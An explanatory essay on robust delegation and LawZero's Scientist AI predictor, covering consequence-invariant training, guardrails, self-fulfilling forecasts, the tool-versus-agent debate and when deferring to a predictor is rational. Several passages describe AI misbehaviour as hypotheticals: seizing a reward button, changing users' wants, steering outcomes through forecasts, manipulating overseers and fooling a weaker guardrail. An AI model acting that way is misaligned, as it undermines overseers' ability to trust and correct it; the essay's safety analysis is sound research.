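# Robust delegation when people rely on a non-agentic predictor

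## What are robust delegation and a non-agentic predictor?

Robust delegation is the problem of handing work to a more capable system or future self so that it reliably serves the aims of the one who delegates (the principal). A patient who follows a surgeon's advice faces a mild version, since the patient cannot check the surgeon's reasoning. Research on artificial intelligence deals with a harder version, in which the gap in ability may be very large and the principal may also have to design whatever takes over the work (the successor).

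One proposed way around the problem is to build a system that pursues no goals. A non-agentic predictor estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true, and its developers do not train it to bring about any outcome. The Scientist AI, a design from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded, is built around such a predictor. People would still choose what to ask it and what to do with the answers, so how much of the delegation problem stays with them is an open question.

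### Handing work to something more capable

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe the problem in *Robust Delegation*, part of a series on "embedded agency" from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. It is small compared with that world, so its abilities may fall short of its goals, and it is made of parts, so it can improve itself. Demski and Garrabrant count making tools, making successor agents, and learning and growing over time as improvement. Each is worthwhile only if the result is more capable than what came before, so although the initial agent gets to decide exactly what its successor looks like, the successor is more intelligent and powerful.

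The problem takes three forms. A human may build an AI system and want to trust it with human goals, which is the AI alignment problem. An agent may want to trust its future selves to keep serving its present goals, which Demski and Garrabrant call the tiling problem. Or an AI system may have to build a successor that is more intelligent than itself but still trustworthy and helpful, which is a harder version of the tiling problem. Demski and Garrabrant compare the problem to royal succession, or to an organisation that must keep its purpose as its members change.

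Principals rarely understand their own goals fully, and a principal who cannot specify exactly what they want will struggle to guarantee that a successor serves it. Close supervision does not help much, because delegation is pointless if the principal still has to do all the work. The successor needs room to learn things the principal does not know. Demski and Garrabrant worry not only that a successor might be malicious, but that "we don't even know what it means not to be." They illustrate the successor's side of the problem with an adult trying to help a toddler achieve the toddler's goals. The toddler may be too confused about the world to have coherent goals, and the adult could make the toddler seem to want almost anything by arranging the questions in a suitable way.

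Vingean reflection is having good reason to trust a more capable reasoner whose particular conclusions one cannot predict. For example, a driver plans a route through a new city before the trip but leaves the details to their later self, who will be there. Standard Bayesian decision theory has trouble describing this because it assumes an agent that already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and so could work out in advance what its rational future self would do. MIRI describes two failures that a better theory must avoid. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning turn out to be inconsistent, and agents that trust without reason can put a task off forever, since they can always do it later.

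Value loading means building what the principal wants into the system, or into the rule people follow when using its outputs. An obvious method is to give people a button to press when they like what the system does, but a capable system that seeks button presses has an incentive to take control of the button. A system that instead learns what people want may have an incentive to change their wants to make them easier to satisfy.

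Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people or machines make choices to raise it. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone will usually find them worse than it expected from the general link between height and ability. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart failure, ranging from this sort of statistical disappointment to deliberate manipulation of the measure. Roughly, the worse kinds appear only as people or machines try harder to raise the measure.

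### Prediction without aims

All of this assumes a successor that acts on goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They trace the danger in current systems to "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. A model that learns to imitate human text may also pick up human drives. Further training on human ratings then rewards its outputs for their effect on the raters. Their remedy relies on the difference between predicting what agents will do and being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence events.

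A non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, compares the aim to the laws of physics, which describe where an apple will fall regardless of who is under the tree. It breaks agency into affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. LawZero wants a system with a lot of intelligence but few affordances and little goal-directedness. Goal-directedness here means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A classifier that learns in the usual way from observed examples has no goal by that standard, but it would have a preference if its designers counted errors on one class double.

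### One question, from data to answer

Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether a new drug for a lung disease will succeed in its trial. (The case and its numbers are only an illustration.)

The work begins with a step that Bengio and colleagues call contextualization, which sorts every record in the data into one of two kinds. Direct measurements, outputs of executed computations and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else counts as a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. Lung-function readings from an earlier study can be entered as facts, but a drug manufacturer's press release is entered as "the manufacturer stated in March that the drug halved hospital admissions", which is true whether or not the drug did so. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with text asserting that the Earth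 is flat. A model trained on the raw text shifts towards treating the claim as true, whereas attributed records mainly add information about the people who make it.

The hospital group is asking about the drug itself, so recording who said what would not be enough. For every recorded claim, training must also treat the truth of the claim as a hidden variable that might explain the record. The company may have reported halved admissions because the drug halves admissions, or because it left out the patients who did badly. The readings, the regulator's letters and the results of rival laboratories change how likely each explanation is. Bengio and colleagues expect facts about the world to dominate, because a single fact can explain many separate statements, but they treat this as an assumption for experiments to test in any real implementation.

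The training target is a posterior, the probabilities that follow from a starting distribution once a fixed dataset is taken into account. Write P₀ for the starting distribution, or prior, over causal models of the world, and Dₙ for a dataset of n records. The posterior probability of a statement y in a context x is then

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

and the predictor's answer, Q(y | x), should come as close to it as the available computing allows. The training objective J must equal zero when Q matches Pₙ on every query and must be positive otherwise. The authors call such a predictor honest, by which they mean calibrated and non-strategic, and not infallible. If every published study of the drug hid its side effects in the same way, the posterior itself could be too hopeful, and more computing would only bring the predictor closer to the wrong number.

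The hospital group must phrase its question as a statement that is either true or false, such as "the trial met its primary endpoint by the end of 2028", and supply a context that gives the dose and the patient group. "This is a good drug" would need to be more precise. The predictor can answer in a single pass, or it can work through intermediate statements that a second component, the Explainer, proposes. Suppose the Explainer proposes "the drug reduces inflammation at the trial dose". If the predictor gives that statement a 60% probability, and gives success a 70% probability if the statement is true and 10% if it is false, the answer is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46. The real procedure would average over several sampled sets of such statements, and the system could show the statements to the user alongside the number.

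Each output depends only on the current query, so the predictor cannot store information for a plan that runs over many conversations. The whole system may still have memory if the code around the predictor includes earlier queries in the context.

That code, called the scaffold, selects the questions and determines how the answers are used. The design requires it to make every such choice by explicit criteria that people can audit. A published prediction can change what it predicts. For example, a forecast of 46% might scare off the trial's investors and end the trial. The 2026 design therefore treats the predictor's released answers as interventions, meaning actions whose effects the predictor must be able to estimate.

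Before the scaffold releases an answer, its guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a harm event, H, that people have specified in advance. It makes one estimate assuming the answer is released and another assuming it is withheld. If releasing the answer raises the predicted risk by too much, the scaffold returns a "no prediction" symbol. A forecast about a lung drug would presumably pass, and the hospital group would get its 46%. The scaffold may also call on other models, including untrusted agentic ones, and use the predictor to check their proposals. Bengio and colleagues accept that the complete system may then be an agent even though the predictor is not.

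### Consequence-invariant training

A network trained to approximate a posterior might acquire goals during training, even though the posterior itself has none. The main safeguard against this is consequence-invariant training, in which no signal rewards or selects a predictor for what its deployed answers cause. For example, if two versions of the network fit the data equally well but one would give forecasts that attract more money to lung research, the developers may not choose that version for that reason. This restriction covers the objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice between saved versions, and it applies whether the consequences are real, predicted or merely desired.

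The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences. Training may penalise it for forecasts that differ from the posterior, but never for bringing about a disliked future. The trial's result cannot feed back into the training run that produced the 46%, though it can join a larger dataset for a later run. Bengio and colleagues sketch one way to enforce this separation in the training objective. One term fits explanations to past data, and another fits predictions of the future to those explanations, with a block that keeps errors in the second term from changing the explanations.

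They also give a mathematical version. Let σ be any relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves all prior probabilities, such as one that swaps heads and tails in future coin tosses. An objective J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ) for every such σ, where σQ is the predictor Q after the same relabelling. This condition excludes steering. Suppose an objective favours one of two equally accurate predictors only because using it makes event A more likely than an equally probable event B. Swapping A and B should reverse that preference, but relabelling leaves an invariant objective's scores unchanged, so an invariant objective cannot have such a preference. They prove that the posterior itself satisfies the condition. They impose it on the training process and not on every intermediate predictor, because a half-trained network will make lopsided errors by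 accident.

The protection extends only to futures that the prior treats as interchangeable. The authors also call it a strong requirement that is difficult to certify from a predictor's visible behaviour, so anyone relying on it would need to examine how the predictor was trained.

Its purpose is to support a theorem about the risk that training yields a dangerous predictor, defined as one whose use, even behind the guardrail, raises the odds of H beyond a set limit. At any step of training,

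probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. Consequence-invariance gives a reason to expect a modest C, because no signal steers training towards the dangerous predictors. The argument for a tiny R is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that does grave damage only if the guardrail wrongly passes 100 critical turns for each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of dangerous predictors would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

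That figure is meant only to convey scale and deserves little weight. A network that misjudges one vulnerable user is likely to misjudge similar users in the same way, so its mistakes would hardly be independent. The theorem does not assume independence, but the more detailed argument for a small R can fail if the harmful mistakes barely affect the training objective. In practice, no one can compute C or R directly. The proof takes only a few lines given the premises, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the premises hold.

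### What LawZero has built so far

The 2026 paper sets out requirements for the predictor, not a finished system. Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization has to achieve but don't give a complete algorithm for it, and they say only that they believe a fully consequence-invariant objective should be possible. Their planned future work includes testing both contextualization and the predictor's caution under uncertainty. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with LawZero evaluating each component at increasing scales.

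Funding and computing resources have arrived faster than published results. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating "core components" of the Scientist AI. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, according to LawZero (2026). The Korea Times' news report *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) gives the same sum without the "up to". Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine piece from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027. They would first serve as a guardrail for other companies' AI systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

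## If the predictor builds nothing, does the problem disappear or pass to its users?

The hospital group that asked about the lung drug now has a forecast of 46% and must decide what to do next, such as whether to enrol its own patients in the trial. One view is that the group faces no delegation problem, because the system that produced the forecast pursues no goals. The opposing view is that the group took on the whole problem when it began to rely on the system. The arguments for both views are short, and most of the disagreement is about one or two of their premises.

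### The two arguments

The case for disappearance looks at the predictor:

1. The predictor has no later self to trust. It answers each query afresh and never rewrites itself.
2. It has no goal to preserve. Its training never rewards it for what its answers cause.
3. It has no successor to aim. It builds nothing.
4. The delegation problem arises only where a system has a later self, a goal or a successor.
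5. Therefore the delegation problem does not arise with a predictor.

The case for relocation looks at the people around it:

1. Making a more capable tool is a form of self-improvement, and self-improvement raises the delegation problem.
2. A useful predictor is a tool more capable than its users, at least at estimating probabilities.
3. People build the predictor and heed it, so its answers settle some of what they believe and do.
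4. Therefore these people are the initial agent, and the delegation problem is theirs.

The premise about tools comes from MIRI's account of robust delegation. The two arguments are more compatible than they look, since a predictor could be free of the delegation problem while its users still face it. They conflict only over whether the problem requires the machine to have a later self, a goal or a successor.

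### What holds for the predictor

The claim about later selves is true of any single predictor, but developers may still train later versions on larger datasets, including records of what happened after earlier forecasts. The change of version matters to users, though not to the earlier predictor, because a good record from one version is only indirect evidence about the next.

The claim about goals depends on how well consequence-invariant training works. An example from Bengio and colleagues shows both the strength of this training and a gap in it. A marker sits on a number line and moves one step left or right at each tick. The predictor forecasts the chance of a step to the right, and any chance it publishes between 25% and 75% becomes the true chance. A predictor could therefore steer the marker without ever being wrong.

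Let b(z) be the amount by which the forecast exceeds one half when the marker is at position z. Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged in this example, so a consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

b(−z) = −b(z).

Steering the marker towards +5 would break this rule, because the forecast would have to favour the right at both −3 and +3. But a forecast that steers it towards 0 would favour the right at −3 and the left at +3, which the rule allows. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry gives no protection there. In a variant, the marker moves around a circular track and starts at a random point, so no position is special and an invariant predictor cannot steer towards any of them. It is hard to know how many special states the real world contains. Users can therefore reasonably expect a well-trained predictor to have no goal, but they cannot take this for granted.

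The predictor outputs only probabilities, so it also builds no successor, but its users may well build one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, list helping to design smarter AI systems as one of the three main uses they foresee for the Scientist AI.

Robust delegation concerns whether the work serves the aims of the person who hands it over, and a delegate without aims can still serve them badly. The weakest premise is therefore the one that limits the problem to systems with a later self, a goal or a successor. If every published study of the lung drug hid the same side effect, the hospital group could enrol patients based on an honest forecast and harm them, even though nothing in the machine had worked against the group.

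The argument does support a narrower conclusion, that the predictor faces no delegation problem of its own. If this holds, it matters a lot, because a capable delegate with hidden aims can look for gaps in its principal's checks, whereas honest mistakes aren't designed to evade them.

### What holds for its users

The argument that the problem passes to users also has a loose premise. A nurse who reads a thermometer relies on something more precise than a hand on the forehead, but nobody would call that a delegation problem worth a research programme. Demski and Garrabrant treat toolmaking as self-improvement, but they state the problem for a successor agent, which is supposed to "robustly optimize the initial agent's goals". Their account therefore only partly supports the argument, and the rest of the support has to come from whatever makes a powerful predictor different from a thermometer.

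Users of a very capable predictor may have no independent way to check its answers to the questions where they need it most, whereas a nurse can check a thermometer against another one or against the patient's other symptoms. A thermometer also reports only one quantity, so the doctor still has to choose the treatment, but a predictor can estimate the consequences of every treatment the doctor is considering. A doctor who accepts those estimates has little left to decide except which consequences matter.

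How much people hand over also depends on how they use the answers. A hospital manager hands over very little by treating the 46% as one opinion among several, but hands over the decision by adopting a rule to enrol patients whenever the forecast passes 40%, even if a person still signs the form. The extreme case is total trust, in which anyone who learns that the predictor expects a quantity to be at least t always comes to expect the same.

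The problem therefore passes to users roughly in proportion to how much they rely on answers they cannot check. For a casual user, the thermometer may be the better comparison.

### From tool AI to oracles

Researchers debated a version of this question long before the Scientist AI. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) on the forum LessWrong. He objected that the institute had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example, reproduced in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no "utility" that it tries to maximise.

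Another post, *Tools versus agents*, quotes his definitions. Both tools and agents calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that scored well, whereas an agent carries the action out. In the post's example, a request to prevent human suffering yields two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases. With a tool, a person would see both plans and could reject the first.

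Karnofsky had also sketched such a tool as a short program in a 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The program turns the user's request into a scoring function, predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome and reports the best action. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied in 2012 that the sketch left all the hard parts unexplained. The program would need to understand what the user wants, model the world, search for plans and explain its chosen plan.

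Yudkowsky argued that the search alone makes the output less neutral than it sounds, since no real program can try every action. Even for the Rubik's Cube, where a computer can predict the exact result of any sequence of moves, researchers needed decades to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. On harder problems, the program would report a plan its search method happened to find, and the user might not be able to tell why the search produced that plan. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a move, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations.

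Asking for plans that people can understand creates a new problem, because the program must then choose its outputs partly for their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the forecast come true.

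The Scientist AI avoids much of this criticism by splitting up the work. The predictor supplies the model of the world. The Explainer proposes intermediate statements because they improve the prediction, and it gets no reward for how a reader reacts to them. But people still have to understand what users want and search for plans themselves, or write a scaffold that does both. Yudkowsky's objections still apply to that part of the system and to whoever builds it.

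Yudkowsky did not deny that routing plans through a human might make them safer. But he wrote that he had tried to say precisely what is gained when a person approves an AI's suggestion, and had not made much progress. That question is still central to the argument that the problem passes to the predictor's users.

In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky's original critique, one reader argued that Google Maps directions are probably harmless, but that most of the benefit of a very capable system would come from big, complicated plans that people follow without really understanding them. The reader warned that these people might help to take over the world without knowing it. A systems administrator added that the line between tool and agent tends to move. He routinely writes programs that answer a question, then lets them act with as little human input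 as possible once they answer reliably, and he still gets surprises despite long experience.

### Oracles act through their users

An AI that only answers questions is usually called an oracle. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists several ways an oracle could go wrong. It might manipulate users into asking easy, useless questions, or change the world to make it simpler and so easier to predict. Both failures require a system that benefits from being accurate in the future. Bengio and colleagues agreed in 2025 that an AI trained to maximise its long-term accuracy would have a reason to make the world more predictable. They proposed training the predictor on a fixed dataset, so that a more predictable world would not improve its score.

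Bengio and colleagues also granted that even an oracle that only answers questions can be viewed as an agent that acts on the world indirectly, because its answers inform users, and users act. They credit this point to Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke's 2017 work on oracles. It comes close to conceding that the problem passes to the users, though Bengio and colleagues treat it mainly as a reason to make sure that the oracle has no goals to pursue through them.

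One remedy is to ask the predictor about a world in which nobody acts on its answer, for instance because someone deletes it at once. The predictor then has no influence on the events it describes. But a later forum critic noted that people want forecasts in order to use them, so the answer describes a different world from the one they live in. The difference may be small for the lung drug, but it could be very large for a forecast about whether a bank will fail.

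The 2026 paper allows for predictions about the effects of the answer itself. A released forecast q should satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

where "do" marks an action rather than an observation. In other words, the predictor should still give the same probability after taking into account that people will see it. Suppose that a forecast of 3% keeps a bank's depositors calm and the chance of failure really is 3%, while a forecast of 80% starts a run and the chance really is 80%. (The numbers are invented.) Both forecasts satisfy the equation, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

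Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of forecast to the scaffold, which must use explicit, audited criteria, such as picking the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm. Where no forecast satisfies the equation, the scaffold can release one that comes close. An agent with goals might pick the forecast that suited those goals, but here someone has to write the selection rule in code and defend it, so the problem has clearly passed to that person.

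### Is a predictor that people obey an agent?

LessWrong readers reopened the dispute when Bengio and colleagues published the 2025 paper, which described a chess program as goal-directed, because it prefers winning to losing, and an ordinary classifier as not goal-directed. A critic replied that one could train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality, and that it would become a chess-playing agent as soon as someone played its top-rated moves, though nothing inside the model had changed. On this view, describing a system as "just predicting" tells us little about what it will do.

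A defender of the design answered that how a system is trained matters more than how it is described. At one extreme, developers might train a system on a company's share price over several years, with the system taking many actions a second. If the result were competent, it would almost certainly be a powerful agent. Training on human feedback, as with current language models, is far less extreme. At the other extreme, the training signal depends only on the outputs and not on anything they cause. An agent could still emerge by accident, but nothing in the training selects for one.

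The critic accepted that there is a spectrum and that the proposal moves in a good direction, but thought that the paper drew too sharp a line and that its safeguards would fail for systems far more capable than people. Another commenter pointed out that if predictors need more computing power than agents to reach the same ability, the extra computing power might itself make hidden agency more likely. No experiment has measured that trade-off.

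Some readers went further and held that any system is an agent if people act on its advice. The best reply is to test whether the system adjusts its outputs to secure an outcome when people change how they respond. Suppose the hospital group decides to enrol patients only if the forecast is above 50%. An agent trying to fill the trial would report 51%. An honest predictor would report 46% whatever the rule was, as long as the group's decision had no effect on the trial's result. The bank forecast does depend on how depositors will react, but only because their reaction changes the right answer.

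This seems right about the predictor, and it rebuts the claim that acting on a forecast turns the forecaster into an agent. It is less reassuring about the predictor and its users together. A commenter noted that many people will use an oracle in the most obvious way, by asking what code to put in a robot and then running it. An honest predictor would only estimate how likely a given piece of code is to do what the user wants. A person or program must still generate thousands of candidates and pick the one with the highest estimate, and that search could push the world hard in one direction even if every estimate is honest.

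Critics also worried that a laboratory that lets its AI explore and experiment may get ahead of one that does not, and that a more capable agent might fool a weaker predictor acting as its guardrail. On the second worry, Bengio and colleagues accept in the 2025 paper that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards. In the 2026 paper they answer the first by letting the scaffold run searches, consult databases and execute code, provided that the results reach the predictor only as information. They describe this as separating the question of who acts from the question of which component must stay honest, and they name "external human processes" as one possible actor.

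### What the 2026 safety argument leaves out

The 2026 paper is explicit about how little of the system its safety argument covers. Bengio and colleagues write that it addresses "only the Predictor's own potential misalignment". They exclude three kinds of harm that matter a good deal to anyone who relies on the predictor:

- Misuse, in which people deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm. A drug company could ask which side effects a regulator is least likely to notice, and get an accurate answer.
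- Honest error from too little data or computing power. If earlier studies included few patients over 80, the forecast for them could be wrong without any hidden aim being involved.
- Agentic scaffolds. The theorem does not cover a program that reads the forecasts and orders the drug without asking anyone.

The paper also leaves open whether the posterior captures the relevant dangers, and whether someone could rig the prior or the data so that an honest posterior leads users towards harm. It sets aside both deliberately deceptive queries and deployments in which several predictors interact.

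The guardrail checks one answer at a time, so many acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk. It measures risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. Suppose that each answer raises the log-odds by 0.01, which is below the limit for a single answer, and that these increases add up. After 500 answers the log-odds have risen by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148 and turns a risk of 1 in 10,000 into one of about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues do not assume that risks add up like this, but they say that anyone deploying a real system must establish how they combine. Their wider safety argument, though not the theorem itself, also requires the whole series of answers to stay within a safe limit when the predictor matches the posterior exactly, which someone must check or assume.

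The guardrail also treats not answering as the cautious option. That is sensible when a user asks how to make a poison. But during an epidemic, a hospital that gets no forecast may make a worse decision than one that gets a risky forecast. According to the paper, cases where abstaining is itself dangerous need a separate analysis.

These exclusions are reasonable for a theorem about one component, but they leave everything outside that component to the people who ask the questions, write the scaffold and choose the harm event. Bengio and colleagues had already written in 2025 that technical solutions alone could not deal with misuse or with users who turn the predictor into an agent, and they also called for laws, regulation and international treaties.

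### Person and predictor as one agent

A middle view, between the problem disappearing and passing to the predictor's users, treats the person and the predictor together as one agent. A commenter on the 2025 paper compared this idea to the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The person does not understand Chinese, but some philosophers reply that the whole system does. Similarly, the predictor and its user together might be an agent even if the predictor alone is not.

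The problem plausibly passes in part to the predictor's users. Agency can be broken down into intelligence, goals and the ability to act, and Bengio and colleagues argue that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. The predictor has only intelligence, but its user has goals and can act, so together they have all three. Some of the danger therefore remains, but not all of it, because the goals are human ones and people can question them.

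This view mainly clarifies who is delegating to whom. The hospital group is in effect handing its work to its later self, which will have the predictor. It cannot foresee what its later self will conclude, and it has to trust that its later self will still want what it wants now. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time. The form of the problem that fits best is therefore the tiling problem, in which an agent has to trust its future selves.

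When people rely on a predictor, their goals can drift even though the predictor has no goals. A hospital that gets very good forecasts of survival but poor forecasts of patients' comfort may gradually come to base its decisions on survival. This can happen without anyone having given the predictor the wrong values, and the staff might deny that their own values had changed.

The middle view also draws attention to people outside the pair. A hospital board already delegates to its managers, and its oversight depends partly on being able to follow what they do. If only the managers have a powerful predictor, they become more capable delegates with human interests of their own. An honest predictor cannot remove that problem, and it could make it worse by giving the managers much better foresight.

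The "one agent" view can mislead if people take it too literally. A hospital group contains doctors, accountants and lawyers who want different things, and the predictor shares none of their aims. It also matters whether the person working with the predictor makes the decisions or just approves whatever comes up. A person who makes the decisions stops the process when they have doubts. If they only give approval, the outcome depends mostly on the scaffold and the question it sends to the predictor, and the person has little influence.

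### Where each part of the problem goes

The table applies these arguments to the parts of the delegation problem. The entries marked "removed" and "reduced" hold only if the developers have trained the predictor as the 2026 paper requires.

| Part of the problem | What happens to it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the successor | Reduced | Users need not judge the predictor's loyalty, but they must still judge its accuracy on questions they cannot check. |
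| Keeping the successor's goals stable | Removed | The predictor has no goals that could change, though its users' goals still can. |
| Value loading | Passed to people | Someone must define the harm event, set the risk limits and decide what plans are for. |
| Goodhart effects | Passed to people | The predictor does not try to raise any measure, but people and scaffolds may choose whatever plan gets the best estimate. |
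| Manipulation of the overseer | Reduced | Training does not reward answers for their effect on readers, but agents that the predictor checks may still try to mislead people. |
| A successor that turns on its maker | Reduced | A predictor without goals has no reason to turn on anyone, but people may use it to build a system that does. |
| Choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts | Newly created | Several forecasts may be equally accurate once released, so people must write a rule for choosing one. |

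## When is it rational to adopt a predictor's judgment as one's own?

The hospital group can weigh its 46% forecast against other evidence, or it can adopt the predictor's probabilities as its own and act on them. Philosophers have worked out fairly precisely when it is rational to defer to another source in this way, and the conditions are strict. They mostly had human experts and future selves in mind, but their results apply to any source of probabilities, including a predictor without goals. The mathematics describes what a rational person would do, which may differ from how people treat advice from machines.

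### Reflection and the modest expert

The simplest rule is to copy the expert. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed such a rule in 1984, the reflection principle, for a person's own future beliefs. Schwarz, in *Desire Reflection*, writes it as

P₁(A | P₂(A) = x) = x,

where P₁ is the person's probability now and P₂ is their probability later. Someone who learns that they will give rain a 70% chance tomorrow should give it 70% today. If P₂ stands for the predictor's probability instead, the rule tells the hospital group to believe 46% as soon as it hears 46%.

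Critics soon found exceptions. In Schwarz's example, a person knows that a blow to the head tomorrow will make them believe that the Earth is flat, but this gives them no reason to believe it now. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to critics whose cases mostly resembled that of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disturb his judgment. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, finds many apparent counterexamples, and Spohn (2023) says it is well known that the principle holds only under restrictions. In all these cases, the later self's judgment may have gone wrong, so a defender could limit the principle to reliable sources.

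Reflection, the rule of adopting an expert's probability as one's own, can fail even when the expert is reliable. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls an expert modest if it is less than certain that its own opinions are the expert's opinions. Suppose the world is in state a or state b, and the expert gives a 70% probability to a in state a and a 40% probability to a in state b. If a person who knows this learns that the expert's figure is 70%, they should be certain that the state is a, but reflection would make them only 70% confident. The same conflict arises with any modest expert, because learning the expert's opinion gives the person information that the expert was unsure of.

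A predictor would probably be modest in this sense. A network of fixed size cannot run a full copy of itself to find out what probability it gives to some other statement, so if someone asks for that probability, its answer should include some uncertainty.

Some philosophers repaired the rule by telling people to adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this repaired rule is too weak. They describe an expert that always gives the true state a probability of only 20%, so it always picks the losing side of an even bet on which state is true. The repaired rule still permits people to defer to this expert, because both the expert and the person would become certain of the true state once they learned which opinions the expert holds.

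### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues start from decisions instead. On their account, a person defers to an expert if, whatever the decision, they would rather let the expert's probabilities make it than their own. This is like a power of attorney. They then ask how the person's opinions must relate to the expert's for that preference to be rational, and the answer is total trust:

E[X | predictor's expectation of X ≥ t] ≥ t

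for every quantity X and every number t. The E on the left is the person's own expectation. X could be the number of patients who survive, the cost of a trial or the payoff of a plan. If the group learns that the predictor expects at least 300 survivors, it must then expect at least 300 as well. The condition also implies its mirror image, with "at most" in place of "at least".

Total trust allows for modesty because it requires only a minimum probability, not an exact match. In the 70% and 40% example, a person who learns that the expert gives state a at least 70% becomes certain of a. That violates reflection but satisfies total trust, which only requires the person's probability to be at least 70%.

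The central theorem is that a person totally trusts an expert if and only if they weakly prefer delegation in every decision. If trust fails for even one quantity at one threshold, there is a decision the person would rather make alone. Suppose the person expects X to be worth only r, given that the predictor's estimate of X is at least t, and r is less than t. Offer them a choice between X and a sure payment s, where s lies between r and t and is close enough to t that s is the better choice by the predictor's probabilities in every other case. Delegation then yields X exactly when the person expects X to be worth less than s, and yields s the rest of the time, so the person would do better by always taking s.

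To prove the other direction, Dorst and colleagues start from a decision in which delegation loses. They find an option O and a positive number t such that the predictor expects O to beat its own choice by at least t only in states where O is that choice. (A modest predictor can expect this because it is unsure which option its probabilities favour.) The real gain in those states is zero, so total trust fails.

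Trust must cover every quantity, because trusting each of a predictor's probabilities separately does not justify trusting the choice they jointly recommend. This matters for a system that returns probabilities one statement at a time. Dorst and colleagues constructed a case with three possible states in which a person trusts the expert about the probability of every event, and even about every conditional probability. An option pays 29, −3 or −13 depending on the state. The expert expects a gain whichever state is actual (6.9, 0.3 or 0.6), while the person expects a loss of 0.26. Since the expert would favour the option in any state, hearing that it does so teaches the person nothing, and they would rather refuse. Trust in the probability of an event is enough for a bet on a single yes-or-no question, but most plans have more than two outcomes.

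If a person totally trusts a predictor, their current probabilities must be an average of the ones it might return, which gives a quick test. Managers who give a side effect a 5% chance, but are sure that the predictor will return at least 20%, don't totally trust it. If they did, their own estimate would already be at least 20%.

Dorst and colleagues also show that a person totally trusts an expert about a quantity if and only if they expect the expert's estimate to be more accurate than their own on every proper scoring rule, that is, every measure on which forecasters expect to do best by giving their true estimate. Doing better on one popular measure is not enough. In an example from the paper, a person gives an event a 40% chance. Half the time the expert says 90%, and the event then happens in 80% of cases. The rest of the time the expert says 40%, and the event never happens. On the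 Brier score, which averages the squared distance between forecast and outcome, the person expects 0.24 for themselves and 0.165 for the expert, where lower is better. Yet anyone who relied on the expert's 90% to take a bet that breaks even at 85% would lose money on average.

### What delegation is worth

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of total trust to delegating decisions to AI systems. Its simplest example again has two states. If we apply this to the lung drug, the drug either works or fails, and the hospital group considers each equally likely. The group must adopt or reject the drug, and it gains 1 if it chooses correctly and loses 1 if it doesn't.

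Either choice is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 to the group on its own. The predictor gives "works" a probability of 80% if the drug works and 10% if it fails. If the drug works, the predictor's expected payoff from adopting is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and from rejecting −0.6, so its probabilities favour adopting. If the drug fails, they give adopting −0.8 and rejecting 0.8. Delegation leads to the right choice in both states and is therefore worth

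0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.

Delegating to the predictor is worth as much as knowing the truth, even though the predictor is never certain. This is only because the group already knows that the predictor assigns the true state the higher probability in both states. If it assigned the wrong state the higher probability one time in ten, delegation would be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The example doesn't explain how the group could learn how often the predictor favors the true state.

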